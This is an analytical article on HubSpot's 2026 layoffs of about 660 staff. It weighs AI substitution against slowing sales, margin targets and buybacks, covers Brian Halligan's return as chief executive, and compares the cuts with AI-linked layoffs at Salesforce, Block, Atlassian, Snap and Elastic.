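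Juviler argued that the craft still mattered because a blog post competes with dozens or hundreds of others on the same topic, and a generic AI article that someone has lightly polished won't win readers. The new process also saved time in some places but added it in others. The update date on Juviler's article is 19 October 2026, 13 days after HubSpot announced the cuts, and Juviler writes in the present tense about managing the team.

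With a 60% saving, an article that used to take a writer ten hours now takes four. HubSpot could use that time to publish more, improve each article or employ fewer writers. But articles had also become less valuable to the company. Educational content, including blog posts, brought in 61% of HubSpot's leads in 2022 and 28% in 2025, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *A marketing code red*. If HubSpot did cut writers in October, it would be very hard to tell whether AI had replaced them or the company wanted fewer articles, because AI had reduced both the work each article took and the benefit of publishing it.

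### How well the denial holds up

On the August earnings call, Rangan sounded much more like a chief executive saving labour with AI. Rangan said that HubSpot was "doing more with less" and that this was "showing up in the numbers", and pointed to rising profit margins. HubSpot had also reorganised into smaller teams working in six-week cycles.

But on the same call, finance chief Kate Bueker said margins had risen because HubSpot was disciplined about spending on staff, and that AI costs had offset part of the gain, according to HubSpot's transcript. AI may have made it easier to hire fewer people, but the only direct effect Bueker mentioned was an expense. The six-week cycles are weak evidence too. Rangan's April account places them in a phase that ended in 2025, so they don't explain the October 2026 job cuts.

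The timing supports Rangan more generally. By the end of 2025, 94% of employees were using AI every week, and the blog had been AI-first for half a year. Yet HubSpot's workforce grew by almost 8% that year, so if AI was replacing workers, HubSpot was hiring others faster. The agents did improve during 2026, but Customer Agent's resolution rate for HubSpot's customers rose by only seven percentage points between April and August, too little to explain a shift from steady hiring to 660 job cuts. Slower sales are a more obvious candidate.

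AI may still have played an indirect part. Rangan argued in April that making every employee more efficient does little for a company unless it redesigns itself around AI. At HubSpot, an engineer who needs to understand some code now asks an AI agent instead of a colleague, and a sales manager who wants to know why a deal has stalled asks an AI assistant instead of pulling a report. Passing on such information is a large part of a middle manager's job, so a company that thinks AI can do it will want fewer layers of management.

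On this reading, AI made the flatter structure possible without doing all of any dismissed person's job, and Rangan's denial would be true only in a narrow sense. This is plausible, but companies were removing layers of management long before they had AI, and HubSpot has not said that AI is why it no longer needs the layers it cut.

A breakdown of the cuts by team would help a lot in judging whether AI replaced the workers. In April, Rangan sorted HubSpot's teams by how far they had got with AI. Engineering, support and marketing were furthest ahead, and recruiting and operations had clear tasks to automate. Sales, customer success and product had the most potential but still needed heavy investment. If AI replaced the workers, engineering, support and marketing should have lost the most people, probably followed by recruiting and operations. Heavy losses in sales would be better explained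 by weaker demand or the simpler way of selling.

At least one reviewer distrusted the company's explanations before October. In *Mix of good & bad* (2025), an anonymous review on Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers, the reviewer complained of layoffs after the chief executive had repeatedly said none were coming, and of layoffs "packaged as reorgs". This is one person's complaint from ten months before the cuts, and it doesn't mention AI. The reviewer suspected HubSpot of describing ordinary cost-cutting as a change of structure, and Rangan's denial about AI doesn't address that suspicion.

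Investment analysts were also pressing HubSpot. In August, Samad Samana of the investment bank Jefferies asked whether the company needed to make "more aggressive moves" in response to AI. Rangan replied at length about free trials, lower prices and earlier talks with customers' executives, but did not mention job cuts, which the board approved eight weeks later.

### Is HubSpot reinvesting the savings?

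If the cuts were a reallocation, HubSpot should be spending the savings on its AI business. Byerly reports that Bueker said in November HubSpot was reinvesting savings from the October reorganisation.

If each of the 660 jobs cost HubSpot $170,000 a year in pay and benefits, the cuts would save about $112 million a year, or 3% of the revenue it expected for 2026. HubSpot could spend half the savings on new posts at the same average cost and hire 330 people, so its workforce would shrink by 330 instead of 660. But it could also reinvest the money in computing for its agents or in payments to partners, neither of which would create many jobs at HubSpot. Bueker's statement could therefore be true even if the workforce shrank by the full 660.

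HubSpot was adding solution consultants to help customers adopt agents, which is some evidence of reallocation. But it was also relying on partners, who work for other companies.

HubSpot could have afforded new AI staff without dismissing anyone. It ended September with $1.3 billion in cash and marketable securities, and in that quarter it spent more than $237 million buying back its own shares, about twice the yearly savings in the example. The argument for reallocation therefore can't depend on a shortage of money. HubSpot must also have wanted less of the work that the 660 people did, or wanted to hold down its costs. It had already promised investors a higher profit margin in 2027, and money it spends on AI can't go toward that margin.

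Job advertisements are a more direct test, but the kind of vacancy matters more than the number, because a company of this size always has to replace people who leave. HubSpot was hiring cautiously just before the cuts, and according to Byerly this helped raise its third-quarter margin.

When Brian Halligan returned as chief executive in November, he told Bloomberg that he didn't want to see HubSpot "shrink", according to Dina (2026), in *Co-founder Brian Halligan returns as HubSpot CEO, replacing Rangan*. That gives a clearer standard for judging the reallocation claim, though he could have meant revenue as much as staff. The workforce figure for the end of 2026 will be hard to interpret, since some of the 660 may still be on the payroll. A count from late 2027 would show more clearly whether HubSpot had moved the jobs or just cut them.

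### The same cut in 2023

HubSpot did not mention AI when it made its earlier 7% cut, in January 2023. The letter to staff, HubSpot (2023), explains that business boomed during the pandemic and then slowed more sharply than the company expected. Customers had tighter budgets and took longer to decide. HubSpot had already slowed hiring, cut travel and found other work for teams with too little to do, but Rangan wrote that this was no longer enough.

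Rangan gave two reasons for going further. Several teams had hired faster than revenue grew, and HubSpot needed to free up money for new products and internal efficiency. With the second reason, Rangan was already claiming that HubSpot would reallocate money, nearly four years before the October letter.

The comparison shows that HubSpot can make a 7% job cut for reasons other than AI. A promise to invest in the future is also weak evidence of an AI strategy, because HubSpot made a similar promise when it had no AI strategy to announce. In August 2026, Rangan described cautious customers and slow decisions, as in the 2023 letter.

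The first cut left HubSpot with about 6,900 employees. By the end of 2024, it had added more than twice as many people as it had dismissed. That growth is consistent with the promise to invest, although rising sales could have paid for the new staff anyway.

The over-hiring explanation fits the 2026 cut less well. HubSpot's workforce grew by almost 8% in 2025 and by about 6% at most in 2026 before the cuts, while revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 20% higher than a year earlier. HubSpot could still have had too many people for the sales it expected in 2027, but it had not repeated the mistake Rangan admitted in 2023.

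The comparison can't show how much AI contributed to the second cut. Both cuts may have been 7% by coincidence, or because the board found that proportion tolerable each time. And in January 2023 HubSpot had no agent that could resolve 60% of its support enquiries, so it couldn't yet replace workers with AI on that scale.

According to the 2023 letter, each senior executive chose who would leave from their own part of the company, considering business need, capacity, performance and structure. If executives used the same criteria in 2026, AI could have influenced their choices even if it had no part in the decision to make cuts. Rangan wrote in April that AI had given HubSpot's support team "capacity back", and a team with spare capacity is an obvious place to look for jobs to cut.

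## What part did slowing sales and profit targets play?

HubSpot probably cut jobs largely because its sales were slowing, and partly because it had told investors that its profit margins would keep rising. It was still growing and earning more than the year before, so it wasn't cutting jobs to survive. But by the third quarter of 2026, its customer count was rising half as fast as at the start of the year.

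### Results by quarter

The table draws on HubSpot's earnings calls and its *Form 8-K* filings (2026) for the first and second quarters. The third-quarter figures and the forecasts come from Byerly.

| 2026 | Revenue growth | Net new customers | Net revenue retention | Non-GAAP operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 23% | 10,800 | – | 17.8% |
| Second quarter | 20% | 7,000 | 102% | 20.3% |
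| Third quarter | 17% | 5,300 | 101% | 23% |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | 12% | Under 5,000 | – | – |

HubSpot's revenue growth had hardly slowed when the company announced the cuts, but exchange rates made the slowdown look worse. About half of HubSpot's revenue comes from abroad, and currency movements raised its value in dollars early in the year. Excluding this effect, revenue grew 18% from a year earlier in the first quarter and 17% in the second. HubSpot expected currencies to reduce third-quarter growth slightly, so underlying growth that quarter was probably still 17% or 18%.

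**Net new customers** are the customers HubSpot gained minus those it lost. HubSpot had expected 9,000 to 10,000 in the second quarter. Finance chief Kate Bueker said in November that small firms affect this measure disproportionately. A firm on a cheap plan counts as much as one paying $120,000 a year, so the fall in net new customers overstates the loss of income.

**Net revenue retention** shows whether existing customers are spending more or less. Suppose a group of customers paid HubSpot $100 last year. HubSpot keeps a percentage of revenue "in the high-80s" after some customers leave, so perhaps $88 remains. If the remaining customers add a net $13 through upgrades and downgrades, retention is 101%. At that level, almost all of HubSpot's growth has to come from new customers. Bueker said in August that retention was flat for the first half as a whole, so the first quarter was probably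 slightly better than a year earlier.

**Non-GAAP operating margin** is operating profit as a share of revenue, excluding items such as stock pay and restructuring charges. In the second quarter, the margin was 20.3% by this measure and 4.8% under standard accounting rules. Stock pay of $128 million accounts for most of the difference.

HubSpot's revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was $846.7 million, according to HubSpot (2026). Growth of 12% would bring revenue in the last quarter of 2026 to about $948 million, almost exactly the same as in the third quarter. A year earlier, revenue rose by 4% to 5% between the same two quarters. But HubSpot tends to forecast cautiously. It beat its revenue forecasts by 1.6% in the second quarter and 2.5% in the third, and a similar result in the fourth would mean growth of 14% or 15%.

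Another forecast is more worrying for 2027. Byerly reports that HubSpot expected to add less annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of all current subscriptions) in 2026 than in 2025. Much of the effect of that slowdown on revenue will come later.

### What HubSpot knew on 6 October

When Rangan announced the cuts, HubSpot had published results for only the first two quarters of 2026. Investors knew that it had missed its target for new customers, expected to add only 5,000 to 6,000 a quarter for the rest of the year, and had lowered its 2026 revenue forecast by $22 million in August. Second-quarter revenue was $14 million above forecast, so HubSpot had in effect lowered its forecast for the second half by about $36 million, or 2%.

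When HubSpot published its third-quarter results on 4 November, it forecast fewer than 5,000 new customers for the fourth quarter and said demand would remain weak into 2027. In August it had expected net revenue retention to stay roughly flat for the year, but it now expected a fall of about two percentage points.

HubSpot's directors probably knew more about sales than investors did when they approved the cuts on 1 October, the day after the third quarter ended. According to Byerly, the pressure on demand had intensified during that quarter. The directors may not have had final figures, but they would normally have seen how sales were going. The 12% forecast doesn't prove what they were thinking, because HubSpot could have revised its expectations in October.

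HubSpot also reaffirmed its revenue forecast on the day it announced the cuts, but this is weaker evidence of healthy demand than it seems. Wallace (2026) reports in *HubSpot (NYSE:HUBS) Issues Q3 2026 Earnings Guidance* that the company repeated its August forecast of $924 million to $925 million for the third quarter, which had already ended. That forecast also assumed that the spring's weakness would last all year, so reaffirming it meant only that sales had not become much worse than HubSpot expected.

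### Why customers bought less

AI has most clearly reduced demand for HubSpot by changing how buyers find it. Rangan said in November that fewer buyers were coming to the company on their own because AI was changing how they discover software, and that newer sources of demand had not yet made up for the loss. The drop continues a decline in search traffic that began well before 2026.

Some customers trimmed their HubSpot subscriptions because of their AI bills. This also counts as lost demand, because AI has changed what they spend money on. On the August call, Jackson Ader of KeyBanc asked what customers were buying instead of HubSpot. Rangan blamed "token-maxing", heavy use of AI with little attention to what it achieves. AI suppliers often charge by the token, a small piece of text. Rangan expected customers to become more careful about AI spending but couldn't say when, according to HubSpot's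 transcript. If they do, some of this demand could return.

Purchase approvals slowed for more than one reason. Rangan said a purchase that a vice-president of marketing could once have approved might now need the board's consent. One customer buying more than 500 seats took two weeks longer than normal for this reason. AI made some buyers hesitate, because they wanted software that would still suit them as the technology developed. But companies also take longer to decide when money is short, as HubSpot's customers did before the 2023 cuts.

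Part of HubSpot's lost revenue came from its own decisions about timing and pricing rather than from lost demand. The free trials it introduced in April made sales take longer, it lowered its agent prices, and its salespeople spent time in training. HubSpot made these decisions because of AI. On the August call, the company did not say how much of the shortfall each cause explained.

The November results make delay a less convincing explanation. In August, Rangan said that large deals were closing a few weeks or a month late. If the delay stays the same length, it should reduce sales in only one quarter, because late deals from each quarter then make up for those that slip into the next. But HubSpot added fewer customers in the third quarter than in the second, and it expected to add fewer still in the fourth. Unless customers were taking longer to decide each quarter, HubSpot was losing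 some sales altogether. These losses were probably most common among small firms, where Bueker reported weaker demand and greater sensitivity to price.

HubSpot may have lost some of those sales to competitors. Rishi Jaluria of RBC asked in August whether newer, AI-based suppliers were making buyers more cautious. Rangan replied that HubSpot's position was solid and cited the share of deals it won among larger customers. That share gives little evidence about the small firms that accounted for most of the fall in new customers.

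Even so, HubSpot had more customers to serve at the end of September than at any earlier point in the year. Slower growth is a good reason to hire fewer people, but a weaker reason to dismiss 660 existing employees. The profit targets help explain why HubSpot cut jobs instead of only hiring less.

### The promise of higher margins

In August, Rangan and Bueker told investors to expect HubSpot's non-GAAP operating margin to rise by two to three percentage points in 2027. HubSpot was forecasting a 21% margin for 2026, implying 23% to 24% the following year. Rangan said the increase reflected the efficiency HubSpot was building as "an AI-first company".

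HubSpot was already protecting its profits as sales weakened. In February, it forecast a non-GAAP operating profit of $736 million to $740 million for 2026. By May it had raised this to $762 million to $766 million. In August it lowered its revenue forecast but kept the profit forecast, which meant its costs had to be about $22 million lower.

HubSpot's accounts fit Bueker's explanation that restrained spending on staff raised the second-quarter margin while AI costs lowered it. The cost of delivering subscriptions rose 37% from a year earlier, almost twice as fast as revenue. If that cost had stayed at the same share of revenue, HubSpot would have spent about $18 million less that quarter. Research and development spending fell 5%, from $237 million to $226 million, although lower stock pay may account for much of the drop.

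HubSpot's margin target also makes job cuts attractive because of how the company measures its margin. The restructuring charge for the October cuts, which includes severance, will not reduce the margin, but the savings on salaries will raise it.

### How much the cuts could save

HubSpot has not published how much it expects the job cuts to save. The estimate below assumes that each job costs between $150,000 and $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and other expenses, excluding stock. It also uses the 2026 revenue forecast of about $3.69 billion reported in *HubSpot co-founder Brian Halligan returns as CEO as CFO prepares to retire* (Mullick, 2026).

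| Assumed cost per job | Yearly saving from 660 jobs | Share of 2026 revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $99 million | 2.7% |
| $200,000 | $132 million | 3.6% |
| $250,000 | $165 million | 4.5% |

The top of the range is probably too high for an average job. In the first quarter, HubSpot's non-GAAP costs ran at about $2.9 billion a year, or between $310,000 and $330,000 per employee. That includes everything the company buys, such as computing, advertising and offices. But the people leaving may cost more than average, especially if many are managers.

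Two to three percentage points of margin would be worth $74 million to $111 million on 2026 revenue. The cuts alone could therefore deliver all or nearly all of what HubSpot had promised for 2027, if it kept the savings. HubSpot expects to finish most of the cuts by the end of March, so most of the savings should come in time to count toward that goal.

HubSpot is reinvesting some of the savings, so this does not prove that it made the cuts to reach its target. If it reinvested half, the remaining improvement would be 1.3 to 2.2 points. The cuts alone would then reach the lower end of the target only if the average job cost about $224,000 or more.

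HubSpot promised a higher profit margin on 5 August and approved the cuts eight weeks later, but that sequence doesn't show whether the promise led to the cuts. Managers may already have been planning layoffs when they made the promise, or they may have turned to layoffs when other savings looked insufficient. They could also have decided to reorganise for strategic reasons and welcomed the effect on profit.

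### The share price and buybacks

Investors' reaction to HubSpot's August results gave the company reason to worry about its finances. Its shares fell 20.2% immediately afterward, according to StockStory's *HubSpot’s (NYSE:HUBS) Q2 CY2026 Sales Beat Estimates But Stock Drops 20.2%* (2026). Second-quarter revenue and profit had beaten analysts' estimates, but HubSpot's third-quarter revenue forecast was 1.8% below them. Investors evidently cared more about future growth than current profit.

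HubSpot's shares were down roughly 45% for the year by 7 October and had lost half their value by 11 November, so most of the fall came before the job cuts. Dina, citing Bloomberg, attributes the year's decline to slowing growth and fear of AI-based competitors. Investors had also sold software shares in general, so HubSpot's own results explain only part of the decline.

HubSpot responded to the low price by buying its own shares. It spent $211 million in the first quarter, $532 million in the second and more than $237 million in the third, a total of almost $1 billion. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment in equipment and software, was about $510 million over the same period, and it paid for the rest from its reserves. On 3 August the board authorised up to another $1 billion of purchases over two years.

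A buyback leaves fewer shares, so each remaining share represents a larger part of the profit. In August, HubSpot raised its 2026 forecast for non-GAAP profit per share from about $13.08 to $13.27, but only because it expected to have fewer shares. Multiplying each figure by the number of shares expected at the time shows that the forecast total profit fell from about $678 million to $664 million.

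The buybacks cost six to ten times the estimated yearly saving from the job cuts. But buybacks do not count as an operating expense, so spending less on them would not have raised the operating margin. Cutting salaries does raise it, which helps a company trying to meet a margin target.

### Could HubSpot have met its target without the cuts?

HubSpot's finances arguably did not require layoffs. *HubSpot Inc. Reveals Rise In Q3 Income* (dpa-AFX, 2026) reports a third-quarter net profit of $83 million under standard accounting rules. *HubSpot (NYSE:HUBS) Issues Earnings Results* (Walen, 2026) puts revenue at $947.6 million, above the $925.5 million analysts expected. Sales to larger customers were also strong in the second quarter, when the number of deals worth more than $120,000 a year rose 38%. On 12 November, HubSpot reaffirmed its forecasts again.

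HubSpot had also been raising its margin without a large layoff, mainly by growing revenue faster than its spending on staff. In each of the first three quarters of 2026, its non-GAAP operating margin was three to four points higher than a year earlier.

That method becomes harder as revenue growth slows, but it can still work. Suppose HubSpot has $100 of revenue and $79 of costs in 2026, a 21% margin. If revenue grows 12% in 2027, HubSpot can raise its margin to 23.5% even if costs rise about 8%, to almost $86. On these assumptions, HubSpot could have kept its promise to investors without cutting total spending.

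But AI could use up most of that increase. HubSpot spends roughly $15 of the $79 on delivering subscriptions. If that cost rises by 37% again, the rise will take up about $5.50 of the extra $6.70 that HubSpot can spend. That would leave room for all its other costs to rise by less than 2%, which might not cover ordinary pay rises for existing staff.

AI may not account for all of the 37% increase in delivery costs, and computing may become cheaper. But if these costs keep growing nearly as fast, HubSpot will have to employ fewer people or make large savings elsewhere to keep its promise. In that case, the cost of running AI would have contributed to the job cuts, even if AI had not taken over the work of the people who left.

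## What has become of the plan under a new chief executive?

By early December 2026, HubSpot had announced no change to the job cuts, its products or its prices under its new chief executive, co-founder Brian Halligan. Halligan, who took over from Yamini Rangan on 12 November, has promised a broader overhaul than the one Rangan described in October. He has also criticised HubSpot's attention to short-term financial targets, which probably contributed to the cuts.

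### The change of leadership

HubSpot replaced Rangan with immediate effect. Rangan left the board the same day and stayed at the company only until 1 December to hand over. Finance chief Kate Bueker is leaving much more gradually. According to Reuters, she will retire on 11 February 2027 and then advise HubSpot until the end of that year.

Bueker's successor is Karen Burgess, previously finance chief of Adobe's creativity and productivity business, who was due to join HubSpot on 30 November. Bueker will still be in charge of the finances at the end of the fourth quarter, in which HubSpot plans to record most of the restructuring charge.

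Reports of the change do not attribute Rangan's departure to the layoffs. Halligan pointed to HubSpot's third-quarter results, published eight days earlier, and told Bloomberg that "the numbers aren't great", Dina reports. Recruiting a finance chief from another company normally takes longer than eight days, so HubSpot had probably started looking for Bueker's successor before it published those results. The timing of that search doesn't show when the board decided to replace Rangan, because Halligan was already a director and HubSpot didn't need to search for him.

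Halligan had run HubSpot for 16 years before he stepped down in 2021, after a snowmobile accident. HubSpot said at the time that he would stay closely involved in product and long-term strategy as executive chairman. He held that post until May 2025, according to HubSpot's *Board of Directors* page, and then remained a director. His official HubSpot biography, *Brian Halligan*, lists both his new job and his role advising start-up founders at the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

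Halligan was on the board when it approved the job cuts on 1 October. How he voted is not public, but he can't easily present the restructuring as entirely Rangan's work.

### What Halligan thinks went wrong

Halligan told Bloomberg that HubSpot may have focused too much on short-term financial targets instead of great products. The company's spending lends some support to his view. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent more on buybacks than the roughly $904 million it would spend on research and development in a year at its second-quarter rate.

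But HubSpot was already working on its products, with three big launches between April and September. Better products alone would also not bring back the buyers who no longer find HubSpot on their own. Halligan wants to overhaul sales too, which might help bring them back, but he has given too little detail to tell.

It isn't clear whether Halligan thinks the job cuts were also a result of short-term thinking. If he does, he has a difficult choice, because HubSpot may need the savings to reach the profit margin it promised investors for 2027. At $200,000 a job, the promised increase in margin would pay for 370 to 555 people. Halligan could spend that money on rebuilding the product, but then HubSpot would have to find the extra profit elsewhere or break its promise.

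On the day Halligan took over, HubSpot reaffirmed its fourth-quarter and full-year 2026 forecasts. Those forecasts don't cover 2027, so he has not yet had to accept or reject the margin target. HubSpot gave its first 2026 profit forecast in February 2026. If it follows the same timetable, its 2027 forecast will come in February 2027 and give an early indication of whether his criticism will change the company's spending.

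Halligan also said he didn't want HubSpot to shrink or be "swallowed up by a private equity firm". Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually try to raise their profits before selling them. HubSpot could appeal to one because its shares are much cheaper now, while its subscriptions still bring in plenty of cash. Reuters' report mentions no offer, and Halligan alone could not decide whether to accept one.

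His remark suggests that he would rather have a growing company than a smaller, more profitable one. It isn't a promise to protect jobs, because HubSpot could grow while dismissing more people from some teams and hiring in others.

### What continues and what changes

The table compares the plan HubSpot was following in October with what Halligan has said or left in place.

| | Rangan's plan in October | Under Halligan |
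|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Use AI to deliver outcomes for customers | Rebuild the company around AI |
| Product | Add agents to the newly rebuilt CRM | Another overhaul, with no details yet |
| Sales | Sell seats with credits and offer free trials of agents | Overhaul of sales, but no new prices yet |
| Organisation | Flatter structure with about 660 fewer jobs | Overhaul of culture, with no announced change to the cuts |
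| Finances | Higher profit margin in 2027 | Less focus on short-term targets, but 2026 forecasts unchanged |

The commitment to AI is the part of the plan that has most clearly continued. The Agile Brand Guide's *HubSpot Brings Back Co-Founder Brian Halligan as CEO* (2026) summarises his aim as rebuilding HubSpot's product, culture and way of selling around AI. HubSpot's price list also still included outcome-based pricing almost two weeks after his return.

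Halligan's plan for the product is harder to interpret because HubSpot had announced its rebuilt platform only eight weeks before he returned. He may think that version didn't go far enough, or he may be renaming work already under way. *HubSpot Brings Back Brian Halligan as CEO for a Refounding* (Touil, 2026) reported at the end of November that HubSpot still had no product or pricing change to announce.

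Halligan's plans may affect more employees than Rangan's. Removing layers of management mainly affects managers and the people who report to them, whereas a new culture and new sales methods would affect most of the remaining staff. But Halligan has not said what he dislikes about the existing culture, so employees can't yet tell what they would have to do differently.

Halligan differs most sharply from Rangan on financial targets. In August, Rangan presented higher margins as a result of becoming an AI-first company, while Halligan suggests that pursuing such targets may have harmed the product. So far, HubSpot has not changed any of its published targets.

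### The "customer harness"

Halligan calls his plan a "refounding". He and co-founder Dharmesh Shah want HubSpot to become the "Customer Harness Company", according to *What HubSpot's Customer Harness refounding means for you* (Owen, 2026), which draws on reports by SaaStr, a media business for software founders.

In AI, a harness is the software around a model that gives it data and tools and controls what it may do. A customer harness would presumably do this for agents that work in marketing, sales and support. When the furniture maker's customer complains about a missing desk leg, the harness might let an agent look up the order and send a replacement, but require a person to approve a refund.

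If that is what Halligan means, the idea is close to Rangan's strategy, which already included agents that use customer records, and Agent Hub to manage those agents.

The idea could still make HubSpot's problem with seats worse. SaaStr says it runs its own business with three people and more than 20 agents, and that none of the people log in to its CRM any more. The agents read and update the records directly. Such a firm still needs a CRM but hardly any seats. Even if it kept one for each person, three full seats on HubSpot's new European plan would bring HubSpot only €300 a month.

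HubSpot could instead charge for each action an agent takes, but SaaStr's experience shows how that can go wrong. Its agents were calling one supplier's system about 35,000 times a day, and its bill from that supplier rose 40% in a year. Because each call cost money, the agents learned to make as few as possible. At one HubSpot credit, or one cent, per call, 35,000 calls a day would cost about $10,500 a month. At a hundredth of that price, they would cost $105 a month, about as much as a single seat.

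SaaStr wants suppliers to lower their prices sharply. In its example, a supplier cuts the price of each action by 80%, customers' agents do 20 times as much, and revenue quadruples. But if the agents did only four times as much, revenue would fall by a fifth, and the supplier would have to pay for more computing. SaaStr is also a buyer that would benefit from lower prices, and it probably uses agents far more heavily than most of HubSpot's customers do.

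Halligan wrote that he would explain his plans within a few days, but as of 17 November Owen had found no concrete details about products or prices. Those details could affect both revenue and jobs. If agents became the main users of HubSpot's software, the company would need more people to build secure connections to its database and fewer to design screens or teach customers how to use them.

### Where the job cuts stand

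HubSpot has not announced any change to the planned number of job cuts, the expected charge of $65 million to $75 million or the March 2027 date for finishing most of the cuts. Mullick repeated the figure of about 660 jobs when reporting Halligan's return, but that figure came from the October announcement and isn't a count of the people who had left by then.

HubSpot has also given no public update on its consultations with staff, in Ireland or elsewhere. It has not announced more layoffs or a hiring programme under Halligan. On 4 November, before Halligan took over, Bueker said that HubSpot was reinvesting some of the savings.

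Halligan returned less than a quarter of the way through the six months HubSpot had allowed for the cuts. In Ireland, the company could not have given the first notices more than a week before he returned. He may therefore have had time to save some of the jobs, especially in countries where consultation was still under way.

The new chief executive has not publicly changed the cuts, but this is only weak evidence that he agrees with them. The board had already approved the plan, and staff had known about it for five weeks. Reopening it would have prolonged the uncertainty, and some departing staff had probably begun looking for other work.

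HubSpot's fourth-quarter accounts should give the first firm evidence of progress. If the company has recorded most of the expected charge by then, the cuts are probably on schedule. If it has moved much of the charge into 2027, consultations or departures may be running late. If it now estimates the charge at well above $75 million, that would mean more people are leaving than HubSpot expected or each departure costs more.

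### The reaction of investors and analysts

HubSpot's shares rose about 6% on the news, according to Mullick. They had already lost half their value in 2026, so they were still down about 47% for the year.

The increase doesn't show how much shareholders welcomed Halligan's return, because HubSpot also announced the new finance chief and reaffirmed its forecasts on the same day. After the recent disappointing results, they may have been relieved that the outlook had not worsened again.

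Halligan led HubSpot through its stock market listing and to a value of more than $30 billion in 2021, which gives investors some reason for optimism. But the higher share price in 2021 is poor evidence that he ran the company better than Rangan, because HubSpot reached it during the pandemic boom and its annual revenue almost tripled under Rangan.

Neither Reuters nor Mullick quoted any analysts on Halligan's appointment. His promise to rebuild the company sounds like the "more aggressive moves" that Samad Samana of Jefferies asked about in August, but that question doesn't show what Samana thinks of Halligan's return.

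## How do the cuts compare with other software layoffs linked to AI?

HubSpot cut fewer jobs than most of the software and internet companies that linked layoffs to AI in 2025 and 2026, and it attributed less of the decision to AI. Salesforce and Block said AI let them work with fewer people, while Rangan denied that this was true of HubSpot. The closest match is Elastic, a search and data software company that cut the same share of its staff about four months earlier.

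The table gives each company's own reason. The last column is a judgement about which explanation fits best. Procter & Gamble isn't a software company, but its plan was among the most prominent of autumn 2026.

| Company | Date | Jobs | Share of staff | Stated reason | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | September 2025 | About 4,000 | About 44% of support staff | AI handles half of customer conversations | Substitution |
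| Block | February 2026 | Over 4,000 | About 40% | AI tools allow smaller teams | Expected substitution and over-hiring |
| Atlassian | March 2026 | About 1,600 | About 10% | Pay for AI and sales to large companies | Reallocation |
| Snap | April 2026 | About 1,000 | 16% | AI reduces repetitive work | Substitution and cost-cutting |
| Elastic | June 2026 | Not stated | About 7% | Simpler structure, with AI allowing leaner teams in some areas | Reallocation and some substitution |
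| HubSpot | October 2026 | About 660 | 7% | Move to selling outcomes with AI | Reallocation and lost demand |
| Procter & Gamble | November 2026 | Not stated | 20% to 30% of product-supply staff by 2030 | AI among several reasons | Expected substitution |

### Salesforce and Block

Salesforce, a much larger CRM company than HubSpot, made the clearest claim that AI had replaced workers. Chief executive Marc Benioff said in a podcast interview that its support staff had fallen from 9,000 to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". AI agents were handling about half of its conversations with customers.

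Those numbers are consistent. If AI took half the conversations and each person handled as many as before, Salesforce would need about 4,500 support staff. It kept slightly more, which makes sense if people still handle the harder conversations.

Benioff had claimed more broadly in June 2025 that AI was doing 30% to 50% of the work at Salesforce. That figure can't measure the labour AI saved, because 4,000 jobs were only about 5% of the company's workforce. Not everyone in those jobs was dismissed. Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of support staff into sales, consulting and other work, and had stopped filling support vacancies as people left.

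HubSpot has reported that AI resolves about 60% of its own support enquiries, so it could have cut support staff as Salesforce did. But to lose 660 jobs by cutting support by the same proportion, it would have needed about 1,500 support staff, roughly a sixth of its workforce. That is possible but seems high.

A company that sells seats may still say that AI has replaced its staff. Salesforce sells seats too, and Benioff used its support cuts to advertise its agents. HubSpot could have done the same, which makes Rangan's denial a little more credible.

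Block, which owns the payment services Square and Cash App, made much deeper cuts. In February 2026, co-founder Jack Dorsey told staff that the company would shrink from more than 10,000 people to just under 6,000. He wrote that the business was strong and that AI tools, combined with smaller and flatter teams, had changed how a company could operate. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year.

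Over-hiring is the obvious alternative explanation. Block had about 3,800 employees at the end of 2019, so even after the cut it would have had over 50% more than that. AI was probably not yet doing 40% of Block's work, and Dorsey seems to have based the cut at least partly on what he expected AI to do.

Block's shares rose sharply after the announcement. HubSpot's shares were lower in mid-November than on the day after it announced its cuts, so its investors were less impressed by its plan or more worried about its sales.

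Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows the risk of cutting staff based on what AI is expected to do. It shrank mainly by not replacing people who left, and in 2024 it said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski conceded that the emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again. The AI continued to handle many enquiries, so it could do some of the work, but Klarna had underestimated how many people it still needed.

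### Atlassian, Snap and Elastic

CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, lists Atlassian, Snap and Block as technology companies that cited AI for large layoffs in 2026. The three companies' reasons were quite different.

Atlassian, which makes the project management software Jira, said its cuts would help pay for investment in AI and in sales to large companies. Its position was close to HubSpot's. Both companies charge per user, faced investors who feared AI, and described a change of direction. Atlassian's chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, rejected the idea that AI was simply replacing people. The main difference is that he admitted it changed the number of roles the company needed in some areas.

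Snap, which owns Snapchat, said AI was helping small teams do repetitive work and move faster. It had also lost money every year since going public in 2017 and wanted to become profitable, which would have been enough to explain a large cut without AI.

Elastic sells software that companies use to search and monitor their data. In *CEO Ash Kulkarni's organizational announcement to Elastic employees*, Kulkarni said the company expected to keep adding people in customer-facing sales. He said AI and automation allowed leaner teams in other areas, which he did not name. Engineering would have three divisions, each with a leader who reported directly to him.

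Like HubSpot, Elastic promised fewer layers of management. But Kulkarni also expected total headcount to grow over the financial year, which ends in April 2027. Suppose Elastic started the year with 1,000 employees and cut 70. To grow, it would have to hire more than 70 people and replace anyone else who left. If headcount does grow, the cut will mostly have reallocated jobs, whatever part AI played in choosing which ones to cut.

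HubSpot has made no comparable promise about jobs, so outsiders can check Elastic's explanation more easily than HubSpot's. However, Elastic said even less than HubSpot about which jobs it was cutting.

The two companies also had different reasons to be open about AI. Elastic charges many customers for the computing and storage they use, so it can say that AI shrinks teams without suggesting that customers will need fewer licences. AI agents that search large amounts of data may bring it more business.

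### The autumn announcements

By November 2026, the companies linking job cuts to AI were increasingly outside the software industry. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble named AI among its reasons for shrinking its product-supply workforce, and the insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its own cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

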